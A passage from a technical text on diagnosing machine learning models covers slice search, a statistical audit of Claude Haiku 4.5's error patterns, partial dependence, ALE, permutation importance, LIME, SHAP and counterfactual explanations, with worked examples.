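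SliceLine has no such control. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because the tool returns only a few slices, each slice has a minimum size, and people inspect the results with the help of statistical tests. The minimum size does help, but returning only a few slices does not, because the top four of 30,000 are the most likely to rank highly partly by luck. We also can't assume that people will inspect the results. In *VibE*, Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven machine learning engineers at a technology company and found that the engineers seldom checked their explanations for errors before changing the model or the data.

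### An audit of Claude Haiku 4.5

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tested JANUS, a procedure for deciding which error patterns to report, on Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5. JANUS uses a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", rather than searching for slices. For each property, it checks whether the model's error rate differs between examples with and without it.

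JANUS divides the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. In the discovery set, it calculates the difference in error rates between examples with and without each property. It then makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the examples, which breaks any connection with the errors but keeps the group sizes the same. The decoys show how large a difference can arise by chance.

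For any threshold on the size of the difference, JANUS estimates what share of the findings would be false:

estimated false share = (L / K) × D / R

L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys, while R and D are how many of each pass the threshold. JANUS picks the lowest threshold at which this share is 10% or less. For example, with ten real properties and 200 decoys, a threshold that six real properties pass is acceptable if at most 12 decoys pass it.

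JANUS calls a property that passes "confirmed" only if it shows a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction in the holdout set.

In the controlled task, the model had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, and others needed three. The researchers also varied the wording, the layout, the position of the relevant rows and whether the tables included confusing rows. They tested these five properties and five combinations of them on 160 questions. The model answered 102 correctly.

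JANUS confirmed six of the ten patterns. The clearest involved long lookup chains, where the error rate was 65%, compared with 7.5% for short chains. In several of the errors, the model gave an intermediate result, such as the vendor's key, instead of the code. The researchers had included long chains to make the task harder, so this result shows that JANUS can recover a large known effect but doesn't show whether it can discover an unknown one.

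Four of the other confirmed patterns were combinations that included a long chain, and some of these add nothing to the long-chain pattern itself. Questions with both a long chain and confusing rows had an error rate of 62.5%, slightly lower than the 65% for all questions with long chains. This combination passed the test because its comparison group contained all of the short chains. Slice Finder's rule against narrowing a slice it has already reported would help here, because the search would stop at "long chain".

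In the sixth pattern, the error rate was lower when the relevant rows were near the ends of their tables (22.5% against 50%). Repantis and colleagues treat this pattern as specific to this experiment.

JANUS confirmed none of the properties tested on two public benchmarks. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, the model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly, and the researchers tested seven properties. On LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents, they used the 115 questions that fitted their limits on length and format, all labelled "short" in the benchmark. The model answered 56 of these correctly, and the researchers tested 41 properties.

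On the same 115 questions, SliceLine found a group defined by three conditions with an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% overall. The group may reflect a real weakness, but the error rate alone is poor evidence for it. If each condition splits the questions evenly, a group defined by three conditions has about 14 or 15 questions. With 15 questions and a true error rate of 51%, the model would get at least 14 wrong about seven times in 10,000. Forty-one yes-or-no properties make 85,280 combinations of three conditions, so if most of those groups were about that size, dozens could have error rates this high by chance.

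In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties differed by at least ten points in the discovery set, but only one of those exceeded the decoy threshold. Its difference shrank from 36 points to 5 in the holdout set.

### When an audit confirms nothing

Claude Haiku 4.5's errors on the two benchmarks may still have a pattern despite these results. JANUS can only confirm properties on its list, and with so few questions it misses most real differences of ordinary size.

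Repantis and colleagues measured how often JANUS confirms real patterns by simulating audits of the same sizes, each containing one such pattern. The error rate was 40% outside the affected group. When it was 55% inside the group, a gap that would matter in most applications, JANUS confirmed the pattern in 9.7% of simulations for the MuSiQue set-up and 3.8% for LongBench v2. The gap had to be 36 to 37 points for the controlled task and MuSiQue, and 46 to 47 points for LongBench v2, before JANUS confirmed the pattern about 80% of the time.

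The sample size explains most of this. The holdout set for MuSiQue has 75 questions, or about 37 with a property and 37 without. The difference between two error rates of 55% and 40% then has a standard error of about 11 points, so a real gap of 15 points is hard to tell from noise. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 390 questions. JANUS requires a gap of at least ten points in the holdout set, so more data wouldn't help much with smaller gaps.

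The decoys showed no advantage over standard permutation tests, which shuffle the labels or the errors to get a p-value for each property. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10%, those tests selected the same six patterns in the controlled task and none on the benchmarks. At 5%, they selected only two of the six, so the number of confirmed patterns depends partly on the chosen threshold.

The standard approach also produced fewer false alarms. The researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so any pattern found was false. With the LongBench v2 set-up, JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of the runs, compared with 1.4% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with the same holdout check. One reason is that JANUS used only 100 decoys for 41 properties, too few to estimate the effect of chance precisely. In a similar simulation, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the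 figure from 8.4% to 3.7%. There seems little reason to use decoys for yes-or-no properties, since exact permutation p-values can be calculated for them.

The holdout check is worth keeping with either method, but its result depends on how the examples are split. When the researchers split the 160 controlled questions in 200 different ways, JANUS confirmed the long-chain pattern every time, but the combination of a long chain, indirect wording and confusing rows in only 132 of the 200 splits.

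Testing on new data would be better than dividing the same questions again. Because a slice has a description, a team can collect more examples that fit it. To check a suspected 15-point gap, the team could collect about 200 examples with the property and 200 similar ones without it, then run a single test, with no correction for the thousands of slices it searched before.

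## Measuring feature effects and importance across a dataset

A slice such as "night-time trips in rain" shows where a model makes errors, but not how the model uses the rain column. To find that out, an analyst has to query the model with changed rain values for some trips and compare the predictions. Manifold's stored predictions aren't enough for this.

Four common methods work by changing a feature's values across a whole dataset. Partial dependence, individual conditional expectation and accumulated local effects show how predictions change with a feature. Permutation importance measures how much worse the predictions become when the analyst shuffles the feature's values.

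### Partial dependence and individual curves

A partial dependence plot answers the question: what would the model predict on average if every instance had the same value of this feature? Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001. The analyst sets the feature to a value v in every instance, leaves the other features alone, runs the model and averages the predictions. She repeats this for other values and joins the averages into a curve:

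PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, rᵢ)

Here f is the model, n is the number of instances and rᵢ stands for the other feature values of instance i. The glucose curve that revealed the filled-in measurements was a partial dependence plot.

The average can hide a strong effect. Suppose a model's output is x1 times x2, where x1 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and x2 is +1 or −1 with equal chance, regardless of x1.

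| Value of x1 | Prediction if x2 = +1 | Prediction if x2 = −1 | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Changing x1 changes the prediction for every instance, but the partial dependence plot for x1 is flat, which wrongly suggests that the model ignores x1.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting the curves separately instead of averaging them. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one instance would change with the feature:

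ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ)

In the example, half of the ICE curves have a slope of 1 and half have a slope of −1. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves.

The same thing happened in a random forest that Goldstein and colleagues trained to predict home values in different areas of Boston. The partial dependence curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, but some ICE curves rose and others fell. When the researchers started all the curves from the same point and coloured them by the number of rooms, they saw that the predicted value tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and fall with age in the others.

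*VINE* (2019) points out that ICE plots become hard to read when there are many instances, because the curves cover one another. Plotting a random sample of the curves helps.

### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence and ICE both put feature values into instances where they may not belong. In the bicycle data, the partial dependence at 30 degrees includes predictions for January nights at 30 degrees. To avoid this, Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which changes each instance only slightly:

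1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of instances in each.
2. For each instance, run the model with the feature at the lower end of its interval and again at the upper end.
3. Average the differences between the two predictions within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval upwards, then shift the whole curve so that its average over the instances is zero.

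As a formula:

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − c

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one containing v, and the inner sum over the nₖ instances in interval k, which extends from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. The constant c shifts the curve.

ALE measures how a small change in the feature affects predictions for instances that are already close to a given value. For example, it estimates the effect of temperature at 30 degrees using only hours when the temperature was close to 30.

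Taking differences between predictions removes the influence of everything else about those hours, such as their being mostly summer afternoons. If the model computes x1 + x2², the two predictions for an instance are zₖ + x2² and zₖ₋₁ + x2², and the x2 terms cancel. Averaging the predictions themselves would also avoid impossible instances, but the result would still include this influence.

ALE also takes little compute. It needs two model runs per instance regardless of the number of intervals, while a partial dependence curve with 50 values needs 50. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a prediction method, uses ALE with 20 intervals to show how its survival model depends on continuous features.

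But the ALE curve for x1 is also flat in the example, because in every interval half the instances have a positive difference and half have an equal negative one.

If x1 and x2 are related, the two methods give different results. Suppose x2 has the same sign as x1 in 90% of instances. For positive x1, 90% of the local slopes are +1 and 10% are −1, so they average +0.8. For negative x1, the average is −0.8. The ALE curve is therefore V-shaped, while the partial dependence curve is still flat. Neither curve describes any single instance, since every ICE curve is a straight line with a slope of +1 or −1.

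Apley found a similar disagreement for the product of two correlated, normally distributed features. He called which curve is better "largely academic", because nobody should interpret a feature's curve alone when that feature interacts strongly with another. A plot of predictions against both features together would show the interaction.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance answers the question: how much worse do the model's predictions get if the analyst destroys the information in one feature? Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001, but it works with any model. The analyst computes the model's average loss, shuffles one feature's values among the instances, and computes the loss again:

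importance = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(sᵢ, rᵢ)) − (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

L is the loss, yᵢ is the ground truth, xᵢ is the original instance and sᵢ is the shuffled value. Repeating the shuffle several times gives a steadier estimate. Unlike the three kinds of curve, this score requires ground truth.

If the model in the x1 times x2 example is always right, shuffling x1 raises its average squared error from zero to 2/3. Permutation importance therefore detects the effect that partial dependence and ALE missed, although it doesn't show the effect's direction or shape.

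Shuffling x2 also raises the error to 2/3. Both scores include the whole interaction, so they can't be added up as shares of a total. Both also exceed the error of 1/3 from always predicting zero. A shuffled feature does more harm than a missing one because the model still uses its values as if they were accurate.

The meaning of a permutation importance score depends on the data used to compute it. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a model on 20 random features that had no relationship to the outcome. On test data, every feature had an importance of about zero because none improved the predictions. But the model had overfitted, and its SHAP attributions showed that it used several of the features. A score near zero on test data therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature.

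### Shuffling correlated features

Shuffling a feature breaks its connection with the other features as well as with the outcome. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses sex and pregnancy status. After the analyst shuffles pregnancy status, the data contains as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The model's error on the pregnant men counts towards the importance of pregnancy status, though the training data contained no such patients.

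To measure the problem, they simulated data in which they knew each feature's true effect. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1, and features 9 and 10 had the largest weights, 1.2 and 1.5. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly.

The researchers then gave features 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance now ranked them above features 3, 4 and 5 in the random forests and neural networks, and often above feature 9. The linear models' rankings stayed correct, because a linear model that fits the data well also makes sensible predictions beyond it. The problem occurs only with both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination Hooker and Mentch describe as very common.

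A simpler simulation showed how shuffling can make a feature appear important in a random forest even when the outcome doesn't depend on it. The outcome depended only on x1, but x1 and x2 were so closely correlated that nearly all the data lay along a diagonal. Shuffling x2 might produce an instance with x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1, far from any training data. Some trees treat this instance like those near (0.9, 0.9) and predict about 0.9, while others treat it like those near (0.1, 0.1) and predict about 0.1. The forest's average falls in between, so shuffling x2 changes the prediction and x2 appears important.

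Neural networks failed in a different way. Networks trained on different samples gave widely varying predictions for inputs away from the data, and this variation inflated the scores.

Some models make much larger errors on impossible instances. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression with products of pairs of features to the Boston housing data. Shuffling ZN, which records how much land is zoned for large plots, raised the average squared error by about 220. Always predicting the mean house value would give an error of about 84. When the researchers restricted the shuffling to realistic combinations of features, ZN's importance fell to 0.72.

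A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected. One likely reason is that a forest averages outcomes from the training data, so its predictions can't go outside their range, whereas those of a regression with product terms can.

### Changing the method changes the question

One alternative is conditional permutation, which changes a feature only in ways that are consistent with the instance's other features. For example, an analyst could shuffle temperatures only among hours with the same month and time of day. The score then measures how much the predictions rely on information that the other features don't provide.

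Another way to measure a feature's importance is to drop the feature, train a new model and measure how much the loss rises. This shows whether the training procedure can do without the feature, but it provides little information about the original model. It also requires the training data and retraining for each feature.

An extreme case shows the differences. Suppose a delivery company records each distance in kilometres and in miles, and rescales both columns to a variance of 1. Delivery time, on the same scale, equals distance. One model averages the two columns and another uses only kilometres. Both predict every real delivery time perfectly. The table shows how much the average squared error rises after each change.

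| Change | Averaging model: kilometres | Averaging model: miles | Kilometres-only model: kilometres | Kilometres-only model: miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the column | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Shuffle it among deliveries with the same value in the other column | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop it and train again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only ordinary shuffling distinguishes the models, and it does so by creating impossible deliveries, such as one that is 5 km long in one column and 20 miles long in the other. The difference would matter if the company's kilometre readings became corrupted, because the error of the kilometres-only model would rise far more. Conditional permutation and retraining correctly show that either column is redundant, but it would be badly wrong to read their zeros as "distance doesn't matter", because shuffling both columns together, with each pair kept intact, raises the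 error by 2 for both models.

Molnar and colleagues describe this trade-off as a choice between being "true to the model" and true to the data. Ordinary permutation shows what the model responds to, including in situations that never occur, while conditional methods show associations in the data. They warn against substituting one for the other.

The difference is large in less extreme cases too. For features 1 and 2 in Hooker and Mentch's simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that the correct conditional importance falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, even though the features' weights in the formula for the outcome don't change.

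On hourly bicycle-rental data, Hooker and Mentch compared ordinary permutation with a version in which they retrained the random forest after shuffling each feature. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining, presumably because features such as month and season carry much of the same information. The retraining result is more useful for deciding whether to keep buying temperature data, and the ordinary permutation result is more useful for predicting how the current model would react to a faulty thermometer.

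Conditional permutation also depends on how well the analyst can describe the relationships between features. The method that reduced ZN's importance to 0.72 first converts each feature's values to scores based on their rank. It predicts each score from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors, and converts the results back to the original scale. A second method by the same researchers, using artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, left ZN's importance at 54. The mathematical guarantee for both methods holds only if the features are related in a particular way, which may not be true of real data.

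ALE limits extrapolation when estimating effect curves, but it has been hard to turn into an importance score. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two such scores on Hooker and Mentch's simulation. One ranked the features wrongly, and the other gave the correlated features the same importance they would have had if they were independent. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that ordinary and conditional scores often differ drastically for highly correlated features and that both have serious shortcomings.

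It is often more useful to treat overlapping features as a group. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling pairs of correlated features together and then retraining. Molnar and colleagues suggest shuffling whole groups, such as all the features from one sensor.

### Importance in the model and in the world

All of these methods can miss a real cause. Suppose rain slows deliveries by ten minutes, but a company trained its model on a dry month, when the rain column always contained "no". The model never learned to use the column, so even in a wet month, changing "no" to "yes" has no effect on any prediction. The partial dependence curve and every ICE curve are therefore flat, and the permutation importance is zero.

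These results describe the model correctly, but they don't mean that rain is harmless. The stored predictions would reveal the problem, since the model would underestimate delivery times in the rain by ten minutes on average. A slice search would find "rain", and Manifold's feature comparison would probably rank it near the top. In this case, the tools that can't query the model find the fault, and querying the model then confirms that it doesn't use rain.

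A feature can also have high permutation importance without affecting the real outcome. If a model relied on the bad-weather surcharge, the surcharge would have high permutation importance, but abolishing it would not make deliveries faster.

Readers easily confuse the two kinds of importance. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers giving decision-makers a ranked list of features or a partial dependence plot as a transparent explanation. The decision-makers want to know what would happen if they intervened, and misunderstanding the explanation can lead them to wrong decisions.

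### The What-If Tool

Analysts can compute these curves and scores with a few lines of code, but an interactive tool makes it easier to investigate a particular error. In *The What-If Tool* (2018), Google announced an interactive tool that lets people probe a model without writing code. The tool needs a dataset and a running model. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) explain in *The What-If Tool* that users can connect almost any model through a Python function that returns its predictions.

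The demonstration uses census data on 500 people and two models, a neural network and a linear classifier, that predict whether each person earned at least $50,000 a year. The tool starts with a scatterplot of one model's scores against the other's, much as Manifold's prototype did. The user selects a person on whom the models disagree, changes that person's capital gains, and runs both models again. Each change adds one point to the person's ICE curve for each model, so the user can see whether the models respond differently to capital gains.

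The tool also finds a "counterfactual", the most similar person in the dataset who received the other prediction, and highlights how the two people differ. Because that person is real, the comparison involves no impossible combination of features. But the two people may differ in several ways, so the user still has to change one feature at a time to find out which difference affects the prediction.

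For diagnosis, the main advantage over Manifold is that a user can find a group of errors and then test an explanation for them in the same tool. She can colour the records by whether the model was right, divide them by features such as age and sex, and change the values in a record from the worst group. The edited record is invented, though, so there is no recorded outcome to check the new prediction against.

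Wexler and colleagues hoped that journalists and activists would use the tool. In practice, it requires a trained model and a dataset, so its users were mostly people with some machine learning experience. The tool keeps all the data in memory, which protects sensitive records but limits the size of the dataset.

Google appears to do little maintenance on the What-If Tool now. RepositoryStats dates the latest release, version 1.8.1, to 12 October 2021. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the repository's last change as 11 September 2024, though Google had not archived it. Teams should check that the tool runs with current versions of their other software before adopting it.

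## Explaining a single prediction

A lender who refuses a loan may have to tell the applicant why. Permutation importance can't provide that reason because it averages over a whole dataset, and a feature that rarely matters can still determine the outcome for one applicant. Other methods explain one prediction at a time. They need query access, and many produce an attribution, a set of numbers that divides the prediction among the input features.

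A very small loan model shows how these methods differ. It approves a loan only if the loan is affordable (repayments take no more than 30% of the applicant's income) and the applicant has a clean record (no missed payments in the past year). Each condition holds for half of all applicants, independently of the other. The model outputs 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, so its average output is 1/4.

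### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates a model near one instance with a much simpler model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as the simple model g that minimises:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model under study, L measures how badly g imitates it, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. When g is linear, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over a set of altered inputs z:

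L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight π(z) is larger for altered inputs that are closer to the original. To explain the classification of a text, LIME works as follows:

1. List the words in the text.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of the words deleted.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original.
5. Choose a small number of words and fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only those words.

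The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction of an image classifier took about ten minutes. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words, which limits what it can express. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no choice of patches would explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

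For tables, the standard LIME software divides each numeric feature into four ranges. The explanation then uses statements such as "income is between $2,000 and $3,000" instead of the exact income. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed that two instances in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's outputs for them differ. They also proved that, apart from this noise, LIME gives no weight to features the model doesn't use.

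The number of ranges LIME divides a feature into can greatly change the feature's coefficient. Suppose a linear model uses a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the instance has the value 1. With four ranges, the instance is in the range from 0 to 5, whose average is 2.5. The other three ranges have averages of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, or about −0.8 overall. LIME's coefficient is the model's weight for the feature times the difference between 2.5 and −0.8, which is about 3.3. With five ranges, the instance is in the middle range, which averages 0, as do the other four together. The coefficient is therefore zero, however much the model relies on the feature.

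### The width of the neighbourhood

LIME's width setting, ν, controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. In the version for tabular data, a copy that differs from the original in k features has a weight of exp(−k / 2ν²).

Garreau and von Luxburg derived formulas for the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows. For the loan model, these formulas give the following results for an approved applicant and for one with an affordable loan but a missed payment.

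| Width ν | Weight of a copy with one change | Approved: each condition | Refused: affordable loan | Refused: missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.88 |
| 1.22 (default) | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.51 |

LIME's explanation of the same refusal by the same model changes with the width. With a narrow width, affordability appears to have hardly mattered, which makes sense for small changes because the missed payment would have led to a refusal anyway. With a wide width, affordability appears about as important as the missed payment, because the copies with a clean record now count almost fully and affordability decides their outcome.

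In larger models, the width can even change a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, for a model trained on wine data, the same feature seemed to raise the prediction at some widths and lower it at others. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, found that some widths could remove an important feature from the explanation.

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend avoiding narrow widths and consider the default, √(0.75 × number of features), satisfactory. But the default isn't very local. With four ranges per feature, a typical copy differs from the original in three-quarters of its features, and the default still gives it a weight of about 0.61.

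The linear model may also fail to reproduce the prediction it is meant to explain. At the default width, it gives the approved applicant a score of 0.83, while the loan model's output is 1.

### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid that last problem because they always add up to the prediction. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among cooperating players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses them as the basis of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), with features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

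The calculation starts with the average prediction and adds the applicant's feature values one at a time. Each feature is credited with the change in the average prediction when its value becomes known. For the approved applicant, the average is 1/4 when nothing is known, 1/2 when one condition is known to hold, and 1 when both are known to hold. A feature's credit depends on the order in which the values are added, so the method averages the credit over all orders.

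| Order | Credit for affordability | Credit for clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability first | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Clean record first | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The baseline of 1/4 plus two attributions of 3/8 equals the prediction, 1. The general formula for feature i among n features is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every subset S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

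For the refused applicant with a missed payment, the attributions are +1/8 for affordability and −3/8 for the missed payment, which together move the prediction from the baseline of 1/4 to 0. An applicant who fails both conditions gets −1/8 for each.

People can easily misread these numbers. If the approved applicant's loan were unaffordable, the model would refuse it, so the output would fall by 1, not by the 3/8 assigned to affordability.

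Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every subset, its attribution doesn't fall.

LIME's usual weights don't guarantee local accuracy or consistency. The uniqueness result applies only for a given way of calculating v(S), and choosing a different way can change the attributions completely.

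### KernelSHAP

Thirty features have over a billion subsets, too many to evaluate one by one. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic method, estimates the values from a sample of subsets:

1. Choose a sample of subsets.
2. For each subset, keep the instance's values for the features in it, and fill in the others from rows of background data.
3. Run the model on these combinations and average the outputs to estimate v(S).
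4. Fit a linear model that predicts v(S) from which features are in the subset. Its coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

In the last step, a subset of size s has a weight of:

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

C(n, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The weight is infinite for the empty and full subsets, so the fitted model must match the baseline and the prediction exactly.

The loan model has only two other subsets, each with one condition. Knowing either condition raises the average by 1/4, but the two coefficients must add up to 3/4 to reach the prediction. The regression fits best with 3/8 for each, the same answer as before.

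KernelSHAP is therefore LIME with different weights and without the division into ranges. With 30 features, the 60 subsets that contain one feature or all but one have about a quarter of the total weight, which helps explain why sampling the subsets can work. Even with sampling, one explanation needs 200,000 predictions if an analyst uses 2,000 subsets and 100 background rows.

### A model with a copied feature

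There are two common ways to fill in the unknown features. Interventional SHAP draws their values from the whole dataset, while observational SHAP draws them only from instances that match the known features. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two give the same averages only when the features are independent, as they are in the loan model.

Suppose instead that a model simply outputs x1, which is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The data also contains x2, an exact copy of x1 that the model ignores. For an instance where both are 1, the averages are:

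| Known features | Interventional average | Observational average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Interventional SHAP assigns 1/2 to x1 and 0 to x2. Observational SHAP assigns 1/4 to each, because whichever feature is added first reveals the output.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue for the interventional version. They point out that a program's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the outside world. They consider it a flaw that the observational version credits a feature the model never uses.

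The interventional version has the same weakness as permutation importance, since it runs the model on impossible instances, such as one where x1 is 0 and x2 is 1.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP depends on the purpose. Interventional SHAP measures how the output depends on the value in a column, while observational SHAP measures how much that value reveals about the output. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if the x2 column becomes corrupted needs interventional SHAP. An auditor who wants to know whether a model's decisions track a feature that the developers left out needs something like observational SHAP.

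Chen and colleagues demonstrated the auditor's case with a model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model didn't use body mass index, but observational SHAP gave that feature credit because it was correlated with the features the model did use. They acknowledge that a simple check of correlations could also have revealed the connection.

They then tested both versions on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their SHAP values and set them to the average one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost inevitable, because the model was linear on the scale they measured, and in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the output changes when that feature is set to its average.

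Observational SHAP did better when the aim was to learn about biology. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP. Keeping interventional SHAP but training a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also helped. For biological discovery, the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of SHAP version.

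A software user may not realise that SHAP values can be calculated with either observational or interventional averages. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with observational averages, but KernelSHAP, as they described it, calculates interventional ones because it treats the features as independent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

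*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, which uses knowledge of how the features affect one another. If x2 is a copy of x1, changing x2 doesn't affect x1, so x2 gets nothing. If x1 is the copy, changing x2 also changes x1 and therefore the output, and each feature gets 1/4. The method requires knowing which feature is the copy, and the data alone can't show that.

### Anchors and counterfactual explanations

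An anchor explains a prediction with an if-then rule instead of assigning a number to each feature. While the rule holds, changing the other features almost never changes the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also developed LIME, proposed anchors in 2018.

For the applicant with a missed payment, "if there is a missed payment, the model refuses the loan" is an anchor. It always holds, and it applies to half of all applicants. It leaves out affordability, even though affordability had a SHAP value of +1/8. For the approved applicant, the anchor must include both conditions, because the model approves only half of the applicants whose loans are affordable. An applicant who fails both conditions has two equally good anchors, one for each failure.

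*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. The What-If Tool looks for a real person with the other prediction, but most counterfactual methods construct a hypothetical one. For the applicant with an affordable loan and a missed payment, the counterfactual is the same application without the missed payment.

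Several counterfactuals can be valid for the same refusal. Suppose another applicant has a clean record and earns $2,000 a month, but her repayments would be $700, or 35% of her income. The model would approve the loan after any of these changes:

- Her income rises to $2,334.
- Her repayments fall to $600.
- Her income rises to $2,100 and her repayments fall to $630.

A method that changes as few features as possible would choose one of the first two, while a method that keeps the largest percentage change small would choose the combination, which needs changes of only 5% and 10%. The applicant might prefer a smaller loan to a new job, but the model contains no information about that, so a lender that reports only one counterfactual may leave out the option she prefers.

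Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, point out that SHAP explanations are always unique, while anchors and counterfactuals may not be. But a SHAP explanation is unique only for a given version of SHAP and a given set of background data.

### From single explanations to a diagnosis

A single explanation can show why a model refused one applicant, but an analyst has to compare many explanations to find a fault in the model. The analyst can compute the attributions for every error and cluster them, for example with k-means, which Manifold uses to cluster losses.

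Suppose human reviewers overturn 300 of the loan model's refusals, and 240 of those refusals have attributions of +1/8 for affordability and −3/8 for a missed payment. Only a third of all refusals have that pattern, so the analyst has good reason to check the payment records. She might find that the system counts payments delayed by a bank holiday as missed.

The comparison with all refusals is essential because attributions show what produced the model's output, and a correct refusal can have the same attributions as a mistaken one.

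In this small model, the analyst could have found the pattern from the feature values alone. Attributions are more useful when there are many features. If the data had 28 other columns that the model ignored, clustering the raw values might group the applicants by those columns. Interventional SHAP would give all 28 an attribution of zero, so they would not affect clusters of the attributions.

An analyst with limited time can read a small selection of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME, which picks representative instances whose explanations don't repeat one another.

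Reading individual LIME explanations, without clustering them, also revealed a serious fault in a classifier that had learned to tell whether newsgroup messages were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out messages. But for one message, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, "Posting" occurred in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

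The held-out messages came from the same newsgroups, so the headers helped there too and the accuracy score looked good. A search for groups of errors could easily have missed this fault, because the headers led the model to correct answers. The count of "Posting" in the training data then supported LIME's explanation. Removing the headers didn't fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

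Attributions can also help once a model is in use, when the correct answers for new cases may not be available yet. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes monitoring the distribution of attributions. A change in this distribution could show that the model has begun to rely on different features, but not whether its predictions have become worse.

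### Language models

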